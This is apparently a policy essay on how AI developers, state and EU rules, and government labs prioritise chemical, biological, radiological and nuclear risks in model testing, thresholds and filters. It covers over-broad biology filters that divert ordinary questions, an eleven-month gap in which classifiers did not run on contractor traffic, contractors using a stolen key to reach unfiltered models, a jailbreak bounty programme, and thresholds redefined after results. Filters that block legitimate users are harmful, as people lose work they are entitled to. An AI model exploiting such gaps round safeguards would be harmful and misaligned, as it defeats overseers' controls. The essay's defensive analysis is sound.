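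Nuclear risk is harder to test because a direct test may require secret information. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most capable models, lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of acceptable methods. A company without access to those materials may have to use a proxy to test for nuclear risk. Secrecy is much less of an obstacle in chemistry.

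### What a single verdict can hide

Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 in each domain and adds protections when the average passes 50. Its old model scores 70 in biology, 30 in chemistry, 40 in radiological and 20 in nuclear tasks, for an average of 40. The new model scores 65, 60, 40 and 20. The chemistry score has doubled, but the average has risen only to 46, so the developer adds no protections. Using the highest score instead would be even worse, because it falls from 70 to 65.

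osint4cbrne makes this argument about combined chemical and biological thresholds, though without a measured example. The Amazon study comes closest to supplying one. A company that had tested only biology there would have found no material uplift and missed the radiological result.

An undetected rise in chemical capability does no harm if the biology score has already triggered protections that work equally well for chemistry. This is plausible for account checks and security against theft. But the developer would have to test whether the chemical filter works, which means returning to separate testing.

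A single category can also lead people to assume the same kind of attacker in all four domains. For example, the Amazon study's nuclear scenario involved a small smuggling job, so it gave almost no evidence about whether AI could help a government. A reader who saw only "no material uplift" under "nuclear" might think the study had ruled that out.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI safety laws, similarly uses one three-level scale for CBRN. The second level covers a model that can help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and the examples at the third level are mainly biological. A model that greatly helped a government's nuclear engineers would not fit the second level as written. OpenAI acknowledges the gap, saying that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting and that it is still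 working on nuclear and radiological threat models.

The most misleading use of the label is to claim that a developer has covered CBRN when it has tested only biology. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 has a section headed "CBRN evaluations". Its contents page lists one section on chemical risks, one on radiological and nuclear risks together, and ten sets of biological results. Three months later, the contents page of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* listed only biological results under the same heading. Readers had to look beyond the heading to see what the company had tested.

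### Reasons to keep one category

Listing all four weapons protects against omissions. Several of the company policies that METR compared leave out at least two of them. In AGORA's text of California's main AI safety law, *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature's introductory findings mention biological attacks but not the other three weapons, while the binding definition covers all four. If the definition had covered only biological weapons, developers in California would have had no duty under this law to consider chemical, radiological or nuclear risks.

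Short definitions also last longer. AI models change every few months, but a legislature may not return to a subject for years, so a detailed test for each domain would soon be out of date. A list of four weapons, like the one in SB 53, probably won't be. The law requires a state agency to review each year whether terms such as "frontier model" still fit the technology, but the agency doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the list of weapons.

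International law has used broad categories for the same reason. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" from orbit. Diplomats did not have to agree on a separate treaty for each kind of weapon, or amend the treaty whenever someone invented a new one.

Sharing safeguards saves work. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, so it didn't need to design a separate set for each domain or each model. A team that handles suspicious users in all four domains may also notice someone who moves from one to another, as Aum did, while separate teams could each see only part of that person's activity.

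Testing each domain separately can waste scarce expertise. If a company has 12 expert-weeks before a release and a useful full test takes five, dividing the time equally leaves no domain with enough for a full test, while spending it all on biology allows two.

Finally, a public table of scores by domain could show an attacker where a model is most helpful or least protected. This is a good reason not to publish detailed weaknesses, but a weaker reason to hide which domains a company has tested, since anyone who reads the developers' reports can already see that most of the results are biological. A company can also give a regulator more detail than it publishes. SB 53 lets developers redact reports to protect public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years.

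These advantages mostly concern the legal heading and the shared protections. Only the shortage of expert time is a reason to run fewer tests, and a company can handle it by testing some domains less deeply than others.

### What the laws cover

The three main legal texts all group the four weapon types under one heading, but they define the risk differently. New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's. Lawmakers amended it partly to bring the two closer together, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

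The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that follow the code must always assess CBRN as one of four risks, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
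| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No number in the CBRN definition |
| The model's role | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Enabling an attack or accident, for instance by significantly lowering barriers or increasing its impact |
| Accidents | Not in the weapons clause | Included |
| Public information | Excluded if a similar version is available from a source other than a foundation model | No exclusion in the CBRN definition |

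The state laws use the same wording for all four weapons, but their effect differs between them. Much of the information needed to make a dirty bomb is public, so the exclusion for public information may rule out many radiological cases. A dirty bomb with few casualties would count only if it caused more than $1 billion in property damage, which is possible if it contaminated part of a city. New York's law excludes falls in share value from that sum.

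The EU Code avoids these problems by not setting a number, but it leaves more to interpretation. It requires threat scenarios, estimates of probability and severity, and measurable risk levels for each "systemic risk". Because CBRN is a single systemic risk, a company could try to meet these requirements mainly with biological material. The Code also relaxes some duties, including one to give independent evaluators free access, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must raise no materially different scenario. This test is demanding if the relevant benchmarks cover all four domains, but if a company counts only biology benchmarks as relevant, a model could qualify despite a large improvement in chemistry.

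### How the harm floor decides what counts

Whether chemical weapons matter under a rule depends heavily on the minimum harm it sets. The Tokyo subway attack killed 14 people, fewer than the state laws' threshold of 50. But the laws also count serious injuries, and hospitals classed about 50 other victims as severely or critically ill, so the attack would probably meet the threshold. Neither law defines "serious injury", so close cases are hard to judge. The 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta would clearly meet it.

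The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a much higher threshold, counting harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the damage costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The Tokyo attack falls far below that threshold, and whether Ghouta meets it would depend on how many of the injured counted as gravely injured. Halabja would meet it, but an air force carried out that attack. A pandemic could easily meet either threshold.

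In a hypothetical set of 100 chemical attacks by small groups, 70 cause 15 deaths or serious injuries each, 29 cause 200 each, and one causes 2,000. A floor of 50 casualties per attack covers 30 of the attacks and 88 percent of the casualties. A floor of 1,000 covers one attack and 23 percent of the casualties.

A floor determines whether a developer has to consider chemistry at all, which is a separate question from how much effort chemistry deserves. It is reasonable to defend a high floor on the grounds that it would exclude few expected deaths. In the invented severity figures used earlier, chemical attacks accounted for nine of roughly 2,060 expected deaths a year across the four domains, so a rule that ignored most of them would lose very little of the total. But those figures bear on how much effort chemistry deserves, and a domain with a small weight may still deserve the next hour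 of work if nobody has worked on it.

Legislators seem to be settling on the lower number, 50. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 with a floor of more than 100 people. The final law uses 50, as does *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft of a federal law from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. OpenAI's legal framework uses a similar figure, but it refers to more than 50 fatalities and doesn't mention injuries.

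A low legal threshold doesn't by itself change what companies test. In the same framework, OpenAI says it prioritises biological evaluations because biological threats could be more severe. The law covers chemical attacks, but most testing effort still goes to biology.

### One legal heading, four separate reports

The law can keep its single list and low floor while developers test and report on each domain separately. For each domain, a developer would describe the attacker and scenario it assumed, the test it used, the safeguards in place and its conclusion. It would also say whether it tested directly, used a proxy or carried over a result from an earlier model. If it had done no test, it would say so and explain why.

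In its account of chemical risk in Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that it did no dedicated chemical red-teaming and names the evidence it used instead, so a reader can disagree with the reasoning. A few sentences like these for every domain would keep readers from inferring more from a heading than the tests support.

Much of this seems possible under existing rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and it prohibits materially misleading statements about such risks unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that declared a model safe across CBRN after testing only biology would have to rely on that exception. The European Commission's text calls for an appropriate number of scenarios for each systemic risk, which regulators could interpret as at least one for each kind of weapon. They could also accept a model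 as "similarly safe" only if it was no more dangerous than the comparison model in any of the four CBRN domains.

The public report could give the type and date of each test and the overall conclusion. Detailed scores could go only to the regulator, to avoid publishing a list of weak spots.

Separate tests don't have to be equally long. With 12 expert-weeks, a company could spend five on a full biological test and one on a short screening test in each of the other domains, and keep the rest in reserve. If a screening test showed a sharp rise in chemical ability, the company could use the reserve for a fuller chemical test, postponing other work to add a week if necessary. If the screening tests showed no such rise, it could use the reserve for biology.

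## How AI developers can set priorities among the domains

A developer has to decide which domains to test before each major release, which ones its classifiers should cover, and which ones get a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability at which it will apply stronger protections. The leading companies all put biology first. They disagree mainly about whether radiological and nuclear weapons need a threshold.

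### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI began in 2023 with a single CBRN category. In April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made biological and chemical weapons a "tracked" category and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories. OpenAI tests its major releases for tracked risks, and a model that crosses the "high" threshold needs safeguards before release. For a research category, OpenAI commits only to studying the threat, working on better tests and publishing summaries where it can.

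A tracked risk has to meet all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the AI's help to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** the same kind of actor could not have done it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
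- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people suffer the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

OpenAI adapted the list partly from Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which came out two months earlier and did not require a risk to be measurable. OpenAI explains why it moved nuclear and radiological weapons but doesn't score each domain on each criterion, so the verdicts in this table are judgments based on past attacks and the published trials.

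| Criterion | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes, for someone with a source | Mainly for states |
| Measurable | Yes | Yes, with fewer good tests | Yes, for planning | Only partly, outside classified settings |
| Severe | Yes | Rarely, for a small group | Only through economic damage | Yes |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Partly | Doubtful | Unknown |
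| Instantaneous or irremediable | Irremediable | Instantaneous | Instantaneous | Instantaneous |

Biology meets every criterion. An epidemic takes time to do its damage, but health services may be unable to stop it once it spreads.

Chemistry is harder to decide. A small group is unlikely to kill or gravely injure thousands of people with a chemical weapon, and Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in the 1990s without AI. But the cult had trained chemists and a factory, and the "net new" criterion takes account of who is acting and what resources they need. A model that let two untrained people make sarin would meet that criterion. Chemistry also shares a category with biology, so it didn't have to qualify on its own.

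Radiological weapons fit the criteria least well, because they would rarely cause severe enough harm and take little knowledge to make. Nuclear weapons meet the severity criterion more easily than chemical weapons do, but OpenAI gives two reasons for moving nuclear weapons anyway. First, the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, so nobody can fully study the risk without access to secrets. Second, specialised equipment and the uranium or plutonium for the explosive core are hard to get. These barriers are a good reason to doubt that AI would help a small group, but they matter much less to a government that already has the material.

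### When nobody has measured the risk

A criterion like "measurable" can exclude a risk because nobody has studied it. Suppose tests in one domain show that AI adds 150 expected deaths a year. A second domain is untested, but experts see a 20 percent chance that AI adds 1,000 deaths a year there and an 80 percent chance that it adds none. The untested domain has the higher expected harm, 200 deaths a year, but it fails the criterion.

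OpenAI has responded to uncertainty about biology by adding protection, whereas uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to the removal of the nuclear threshold. In its Frontier Governance Framework of 2026, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It treated ChatGPT agent this way when it released it in July 2025.

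The criterion is defensible, because a threshold commits a company to nothing if no test can show that a model has reached it. The company could then claim to cover nuclear risk while doing no work on it. OpenAI also promised to develop the missing tests, but it set no deadline, and the 2026 framework repeats the 2025 explanation of nuclear risk almost word for word. A deadline, such as a date by which a government laboratory would run a classified test, would make the promise easier to check.

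Secrecy is a weaker excuse for not testing models on radiological weapons. Amazon's researchers tested radiological planning with novices and published the results. OpenAI puts radiological research behind nuclear research because nuclear harm would be more severe. That is a sound way to rank them, but it still leaves room for a short radiological test.

OpenAI's definition of the nuclear risk covers help with developing or getting a nuclear weapon "while remaining undetected". Read literally, that leaves out help to a government that expels inspectors and builds a weapon openly.

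The 2026 framework covers all four domains because it is meant to show compliance with California's law and the EU code, which both list them and set a lower harm threshold or none. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own priorities. Having two documents is defensible, since the law can set a minimum while the company concentrates on the worst risks. But in the 2026 framework OpenAI also says that it estimates the severity and probability of CBRN harm, and the CBRN section doesn't explain how it does this for nuclear weapons, which it says it cannot fully study.

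### Anthropic's move from four domains to two

Anthropic's thresholds also began with all four domains. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the October 2024 version of the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, set a threshold for help with CBRN weapons. In March 2025 Anthropic added another for help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced both with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only. One covers helping people with a basic technical background to make known weapons, and the other covers helping stronger groups, such as teams with expert support, to make new ones.

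Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, explains that the company narrowed its focus because knowledge can speed up chemical and biological projects much more than radiological and nuclear ones, which depend more on access to materials. Anthropic describes the narrower focus as temporary and says it is working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. The new label was also closer to the company's existing practice. Anthropic introduced stronger protections under a CBRN label in May 2025, but later explained that biological weapons were a major initial focus of the tests and safeguards.

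Like OpenAI's point about physical barriers, this argument applies better to small groups than to the state programmes that the March 2025 threshold covered. Without that threshold, the policy no longer specifies what Anthropic would do if a model greatly helped a government's nuclear engineers.

Anthropic uses four criteria to choose which threats to prioritise:

- The threat combines high potential damage with a high likelihood of that damage. Anthropic sometimes makes a rough estimate of expected harm and sometimes reasons informally.
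- AI clearly adds risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create.
- The scenario holds up against history. Attacks that have been rare or less damaging get lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.
- Some other factors also count, such as whether work on one threat prepares the company for others, and whether an attack would come without warning.

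Under these criteria, an unmeasured risk can still qualify if its expected harm is high enough, which is an advantage over OpenAI's list. But neither list accounts for how much work others are already doing or how much an extra hour would achieve, so the lists can rank risks but can't show where to put additional effort. Anthropic defends a short list by arguing that concentrating on a few threats produces stronger safeguards than spreading its staff thinly, and that those safeguards often partly carry over to other threats. This is plausible where a useful test or filter needs a minimum amount of work.

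If Anthropic applied the historical criterion without its exception, chemistry would probably come before biology, because chemical weapons have killed thousands of people and there has been no known deliberate pandemic. The choice of biology therefore depends on the claim that AI can break the historical pattern by supplying scarce skills, and the laboratory evidence for that claim is still limited.

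### Pandemics before chemical attacks

Anthropic gives first priority in its chemical and biological category to agents that could cause a pandemic. Even if few people try to use such agents, the possible harm is so great that the expected harm is high, and AI could make several of the obstacles easier to overcome. Chemical attacks rank lower because, in Anthropic's view, a group would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to stop the group.

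The strength of this argument depends on the size of each attack. Suppose the police have a 20 percent chance of stopping a group after each attack, and a catastrophe means 1,000 casualties. If each attack causes 15 casualties, the group needs 67 attacks, and its chance of completing them all is less than one in a million. If each causes 200, it needs five attacks and has a 41 percent chance of completing them. If a single attack causes 2,000, the catastrophe happens before the police get one of these chances to stop the group.

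Aum Shinrikyo shows that an early attack doesn't always lead to an arrest. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police suspected a local resident, and nine months later the cult attacked the Tokyo subway. Yet even two successful sarin attacks killed far fewer than 1,000 people in total. Anthropic's ranking is reasonable when the concern is deaths on the scale of a pandemic, but it doesn't justify ignoring chemical attacks that could kill hundreds.

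In a June 2026 proposal for legislators, Anthropic (2026) recommended developer duties covering four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, AI that automates research, and biological weapons. The proposal omits chemical weapons, although the company's own policy covers them. Anthropic chose risks that it considers severe, hard to reverse and plausibly enabled by frontier AI in the near term.

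A short list makes more sense for one company than for a law, because a company can change its list in a month, as Anthropic has shown, while a legislature may take years. If Congress adopted these four categories and overrode state laws on testing for catastrophic risks, developers could lose the duties they have under California's broader definition. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposal, but that proposal doesn't require a list of weapons as long as California's.

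### A threshold that changed before it applied

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has chemical and biological thresholds but no nuclear one. A revision in May changed the meaning of the threshold for new weapons, according to Anthropic's log of the policy.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support | Take the place of the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
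| Harm the weapon could cause | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new version requires less harm but more ability, and the second change proved more important. In June Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors, which comes close to the February wording. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company concluded that its models might significantly help such actors but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic rated the risks from both known and new weapons as low but was substantially uncertain about the new ones, according to a news summary on Webull.

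Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that weapons with pandemic potential should be the focus. But he worries that the new threshold covers only one route to a new weapon, replacing scarce experts. More broadly, he now expects leading companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending.

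The revision has some merit because "significantly help" is vague. Evaluators can more easily judge whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could do without one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic was also stricter in practice than the threshold required, blocking almost all biology questions when it launched the Claude Fable 5 model. This supports Mowshowitz's view that companies take their thresholds seriously but not literally. It also means that readers can't predict how a company will handle chemical or nuclear risks from its thresholds alone.

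### Developers that keep all four

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, now at version 3.1, keeps a single CBRN heading. Version 3.0, from September 2025, set the threshold at giving actors with low to medium resources help that would add expected harm on a severe scale. A model could cross that threshold through any of the four kinds of weapon. This keeps nuclear and radiological risks in scope without requiring DeepMind to decide publicly whether they can be measured. But readers can't tell which domain led to a verdict, or how much testing each one received.

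Meta's 2025 framework covered only chemical and biological weapons, while Microsoft's and Amazon's also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The best evidence for a broad list is Amazon's own study, which found material uplift only in radiological planning, an area Meta's list omits.

Radiological weapons still rank below biological ones. But the result shows that testing a low-priority domain can find a fault that extra training and an updated filter can fix. OpenAI and Anthropic could add thresholds for radiological and nuclear risks without giving them as much attention as biological risks.

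### Which tests could change a decision

OpenAI builds safeguards against both chemical and biological threats but uses biological tests to judge both, because biological threats could be more severe. That is a good reason to spend more testing time on biology, but it doesn't show that a model's biology score predicts its ability in chemistry.

The shortcut is safe only as long as models reach the biological threshold before the chemical one. Anthropic takes the same risk. Its February report summarises the evidence on chemical and biological ability in one table, and every test described there is about biology.

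A test is most useful when its result could change what the developer does. Anthropic already applies this rule to its expensive trials with human participants, reserving them for models below the frontier, where it is unclear whether stronger protections are necessary. Its most capable models get those protections anyway, so another trial would be less likely to change the decision.

Once a developer treats its best models as able to help novices with biological weapons, another test of that ability adds little. Biological testing should move on to whether a model can replace rare experts, which is still an open question. A positive result would call for new protections. If the stronger protections are already on, chemical testing should check whether the filter stops chemical requests. Radiological and nuclear abilities still need basic tests, because most developers don't know whether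 their models pose a risk in these areas.

One objection is that a developer with few specialists will run these extra tests badly. Such a developer could follow OpenAI, which runs automated tests on each covered model and keeps slower "deep dives", such as expert probing and laboratory studies, for cases that need more evidence. A low-priority domain could get the automated test every time and a deep dive only if the score jumps. This would be weaker than a full programme, but it would take little effort and catch large changes.

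### Filters and the cost of blocking scientists

Developers don't have to limit their filters to the domains where they set thresholds. Anthropic runs a nuclear classifier that it built with the US government, even though its thresholds no longer cover nuclear weapons. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about nuclear and radiological weapons and tests those refusals. A filter can be worth having in a low-priority domain if it costs little to run and rarely blocks legitimate requests.

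Broad filters can make a model much less useful to legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 and sent them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or their biology coursework got answers from the weaker model. Anthropic says it accepted this because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

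In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter on more detailed rules, and in its tests the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85 percent. The drop was largest for everyday health and teaching questions. But the filter still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

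A capable model could save lives in these areas. Growing a pathogen is a step in making some vaccines, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. If developers block this work along with weapons research, they delay treatments and defences against disease.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten of every ten million biology questions come from would-be attackers. A broad filter blocks all ten, along with 500,000 harmless questions. A narrower one blocks only 75,000 harmless questions but lets through 5 percent of the attackers' questions, or half a question on average. The narrower filter thus allows 850,000 more harmless questions for each additional dangerous one. That would be a bad trade if one answer could supply the missing step for a pandemic, and probably a good one if the answer were already in textbooks.

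Anthropic tested its new filter to check that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, so the improvement may have reduced safety only slightly. When a company has to give up some safety for such an improvement, the right breadth for a filter will differ between domains. A broad filter is easier to defend for pandemic agents than for toxic chemicals, which many industrial chemists and safety officers have to ask about. A narrow nuclear filter would probably inconvenience fewer people, since most questions about reactors or medical isotopes are far from weapon design.

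Checking who the user is can reduce the conflict. By February 2026 Anthropic had given one large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters and had exempted a few hundred other people. In November 2025 it began granting exemptions at large organisations to individual employees instead of the whole organisation. It has since started a verification programme for life scientists. Exemptions help researchers, but an attacker might steal an exempt account or a dishonest employee might misuse one.

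Developers should also test a filter in every domain it is meant to cover. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. More than 100 people a month take part, but they can try their methods only on eight harmful biological questions. The programme is a serious test of the biological filter, but it gives little direct evidence about the chemical one.

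### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's protections had a large gap in biology, its highest-priority domain. The company pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and it uses the results in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic. The Next Web, citing the August 2026 Risk Report, reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. That is five times the number of people covered by the largest commercial exemption Anthropic had disclosed.

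A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

Afterwards Anthropic used a Claude model to search everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

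This is reassuring if the model flagged the right transcripts. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says other gaps are now more likely to exist. Its February report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low while the filters were still off for contractors, and the company has since changed that rating to low.

In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic ended this access the day it found out.

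These failures suggest that the next hour of biological work would be better spent closing routes around a filter than improving the filter itself. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of the dangerous requests it checks, but 5 percent of dangerous requests reach the model by a route it doesn't cover. Overall, it stops about 94 percent. Improving the filter to 99.9 percent would add less than one percentage point, while closing the uncovered route would add about five. Closing the route would matter even more against an attacker who knew about it.

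A developer should therefore check that its existing filters run everywhere before it spends more on improving them. Each week, it could test every product, contractor platform and internal tool with harmless requests that should trigger a filter. This check would cover all four domains, so a planner should do it before dividing the remaining work among them. Anthropic disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would look for similar gaps, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

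### Triggers for moving a domain up or down

The next table gives a reasonable starting point for a large developer in late 2026, based on the public evidence.

| Domain | Threshold | Tests for a major release | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Separate ones for known and new weapons | Full tests of expert-level help and of the filter | Broad, with access for verified scientists |
| Chemical | Its own, even if it shares protections with biology | Short ability test and attacks on the filter | Narrower, aimed at the most lethal agents |
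| Radiological | Provisional | Short planning test | Narrow |
| Nuclear | Provisional, for states as well as small groups | Short unclassified test, with classified testing by government | Narrow |

A developer can set a provisional threshold by deciding what it will do if evidence appears that its model gives serious help, even though its tests for that help are incomplete. This lets the developer keep an unmeasured domain on its list while acknowledging that it does not yet understand the risk.

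The developer should also publish in advance what would make it change these choices. Any of the following would be a good reason to give a domain more protection or testing:

- **A direct test finds a clear effect.** Another developer could adopt Amazon's standard for material uplift in its own radiological and chemical tests.
- **A government warns the company.** Officials may be unable to explain a nuclear finding without revealing secrets. The company could agree to strengthen its nuclear filter within a few days of a warning from a named agency, and ask for whatever explanation the agency can give later.
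- **Misuse appears.** Two credible attempts in six months to get help with a chemical weapon, for example, could lead to a full review of the chemical filter.
- **A material barrier weakens.** A string of thefts of radioactive sources would make planning advice more dangerous, even if the models had not changed.
- **A related ability jumps.** A large gain in chemistry without a similar gain in biology would mean that biology tests could no longer stand in for chemical ones.

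Developers should be careful when using evidence of misuse to set priorities. The absence of chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's misuse report may reflect what people attempted, what the company's systems were designed to detect, or what it chose to publish. A company without a radiological filter should expect to detect few radiological attempts, so finding none is a poor reason to lower that domain's priority.

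Raising a domain's priority should require less certainty than lowering it. Suppose that an unnecessary protection does 20 units of harm through staff time and inconvenience, while lacking a necessary one does 400. The developer should add the protection once the chance of needing it exceeds 20 ÷ 420, or about 5 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar approach when they strengthened their biological protections before they had proof of danger. A broad filter that blocks many scientists does much more harm, so it would need stronger evidence.

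Some evidence should lower a domain's priority. If direct tests on two successive generations of models, with safeguards removed, showed no material uplift, a developer could test that domain less often. If the law required DNA suppliers to screen every order, and realistic tests showed that the screening worked, a developer could reconsider the broadest parts of its biological filter. The developer should reduce testing or narrow a filter first and remove the written threshold last, because keeping the threshold takes almost no effort.

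Competitors' behaviour is a more doubtful basis for setting priorities. OpenAI allows itself to reduce protections in a tracked category if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must confirm this rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. This has some logic, because blocking a question achieves less when an attacker can ask it elsewhere. But the other model may be harder to use, or its developer may fix it. Several companies could also each stay slightly safer than the worst one and still all be unsafe.

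A company that redefines a threshold after seeing a model's results will find it hard to show that the results did not influence the change. A simple rule would apply any relaxation only to models whose tests have not yet begun, while allowing stricter rules to take effect at once. An outside reviewer should also examine the reasons for a relaxation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's management, has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports since April 2026, but it did not request one for the August report.

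## How safety institutes and governments can divide the work

A public safety institute can usually do more good by starting with work that nobody else can do, above all work that needs secret knowledge, than by copying the developers' priorities. If it copied them, it would put most of its weapons staff on biology, where companies, contractors and academics already run the most tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that a month of biological testing prevents ten units of expected harm and a month of nuclear testing prevents three. If companies would run 90 percent of the same biological tests anyway, a month of biological testing by the institute prevents only one additional unit. Companies can't run the nuclear tests without access to secrets, so the institute's nuclear testing prevents all three units. The institute should therefore put nuclear testing first, even though it thinks AI adds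 much less nuclear risk than biological risk. If companies would do less than 70 percent of the biological work, biological testing should come first.

This argument is stronger for creating a first good test of AI-related nuclear risk than for adding a tenth. It also matters more for hiring than for weekly schedules, because a physicist with a security clearance can't do a virologist's work.

### What only a government can do

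US law treats much information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even someone outside government. Developers have given this secrecy as a reason not to address nuclear risk, but it is also a reason for governments to do that work.

Governments have intelligence agencies that may know who is trying to get a weapon, and some government laboratories are legally allowed to handle nerve agents to develop defences. Governments also run the controls on nuclear material and dangerous chemicals. Their advantage is smaller in biology because so much of the relevant science is public, but they still know more than companies do about state weapons programmes.

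### How secret testing led to a nuclear filter

In the best-documented example of this kind of work, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, began testing in April 2024 whether people could misuse Anthropic's models to develop nuclear weapons. The agency's experts started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

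After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a classifier. According to Anthropic, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into the classifier.

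The NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic wouldn't hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the filter on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of these from examples the agency supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the filter, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the filter and repeated the process.

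In preliminary tests, the filter caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2 percent and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly, which news reports mostly rounded to 96 percent. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* had to correct its account of the errors, all of which were harmful prompts that the filter missed.

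The three percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.6 percent of harmless prompts would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them, so the perfect score does not rule out a false-alarm rate of 3 or 4 percent on nuclear questions.

Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the filter on a share of real conversations. During a period of heavy news coverage of the Middle East, the filter flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second step, in which a model summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The filter also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

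Anthropic offered to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. Sharing it makes the agency's work more valuable than a test for a single company. Only writing the indicator list requires secret knowledge, and once the list exists, each additional company just has to build and maintain its own filter.

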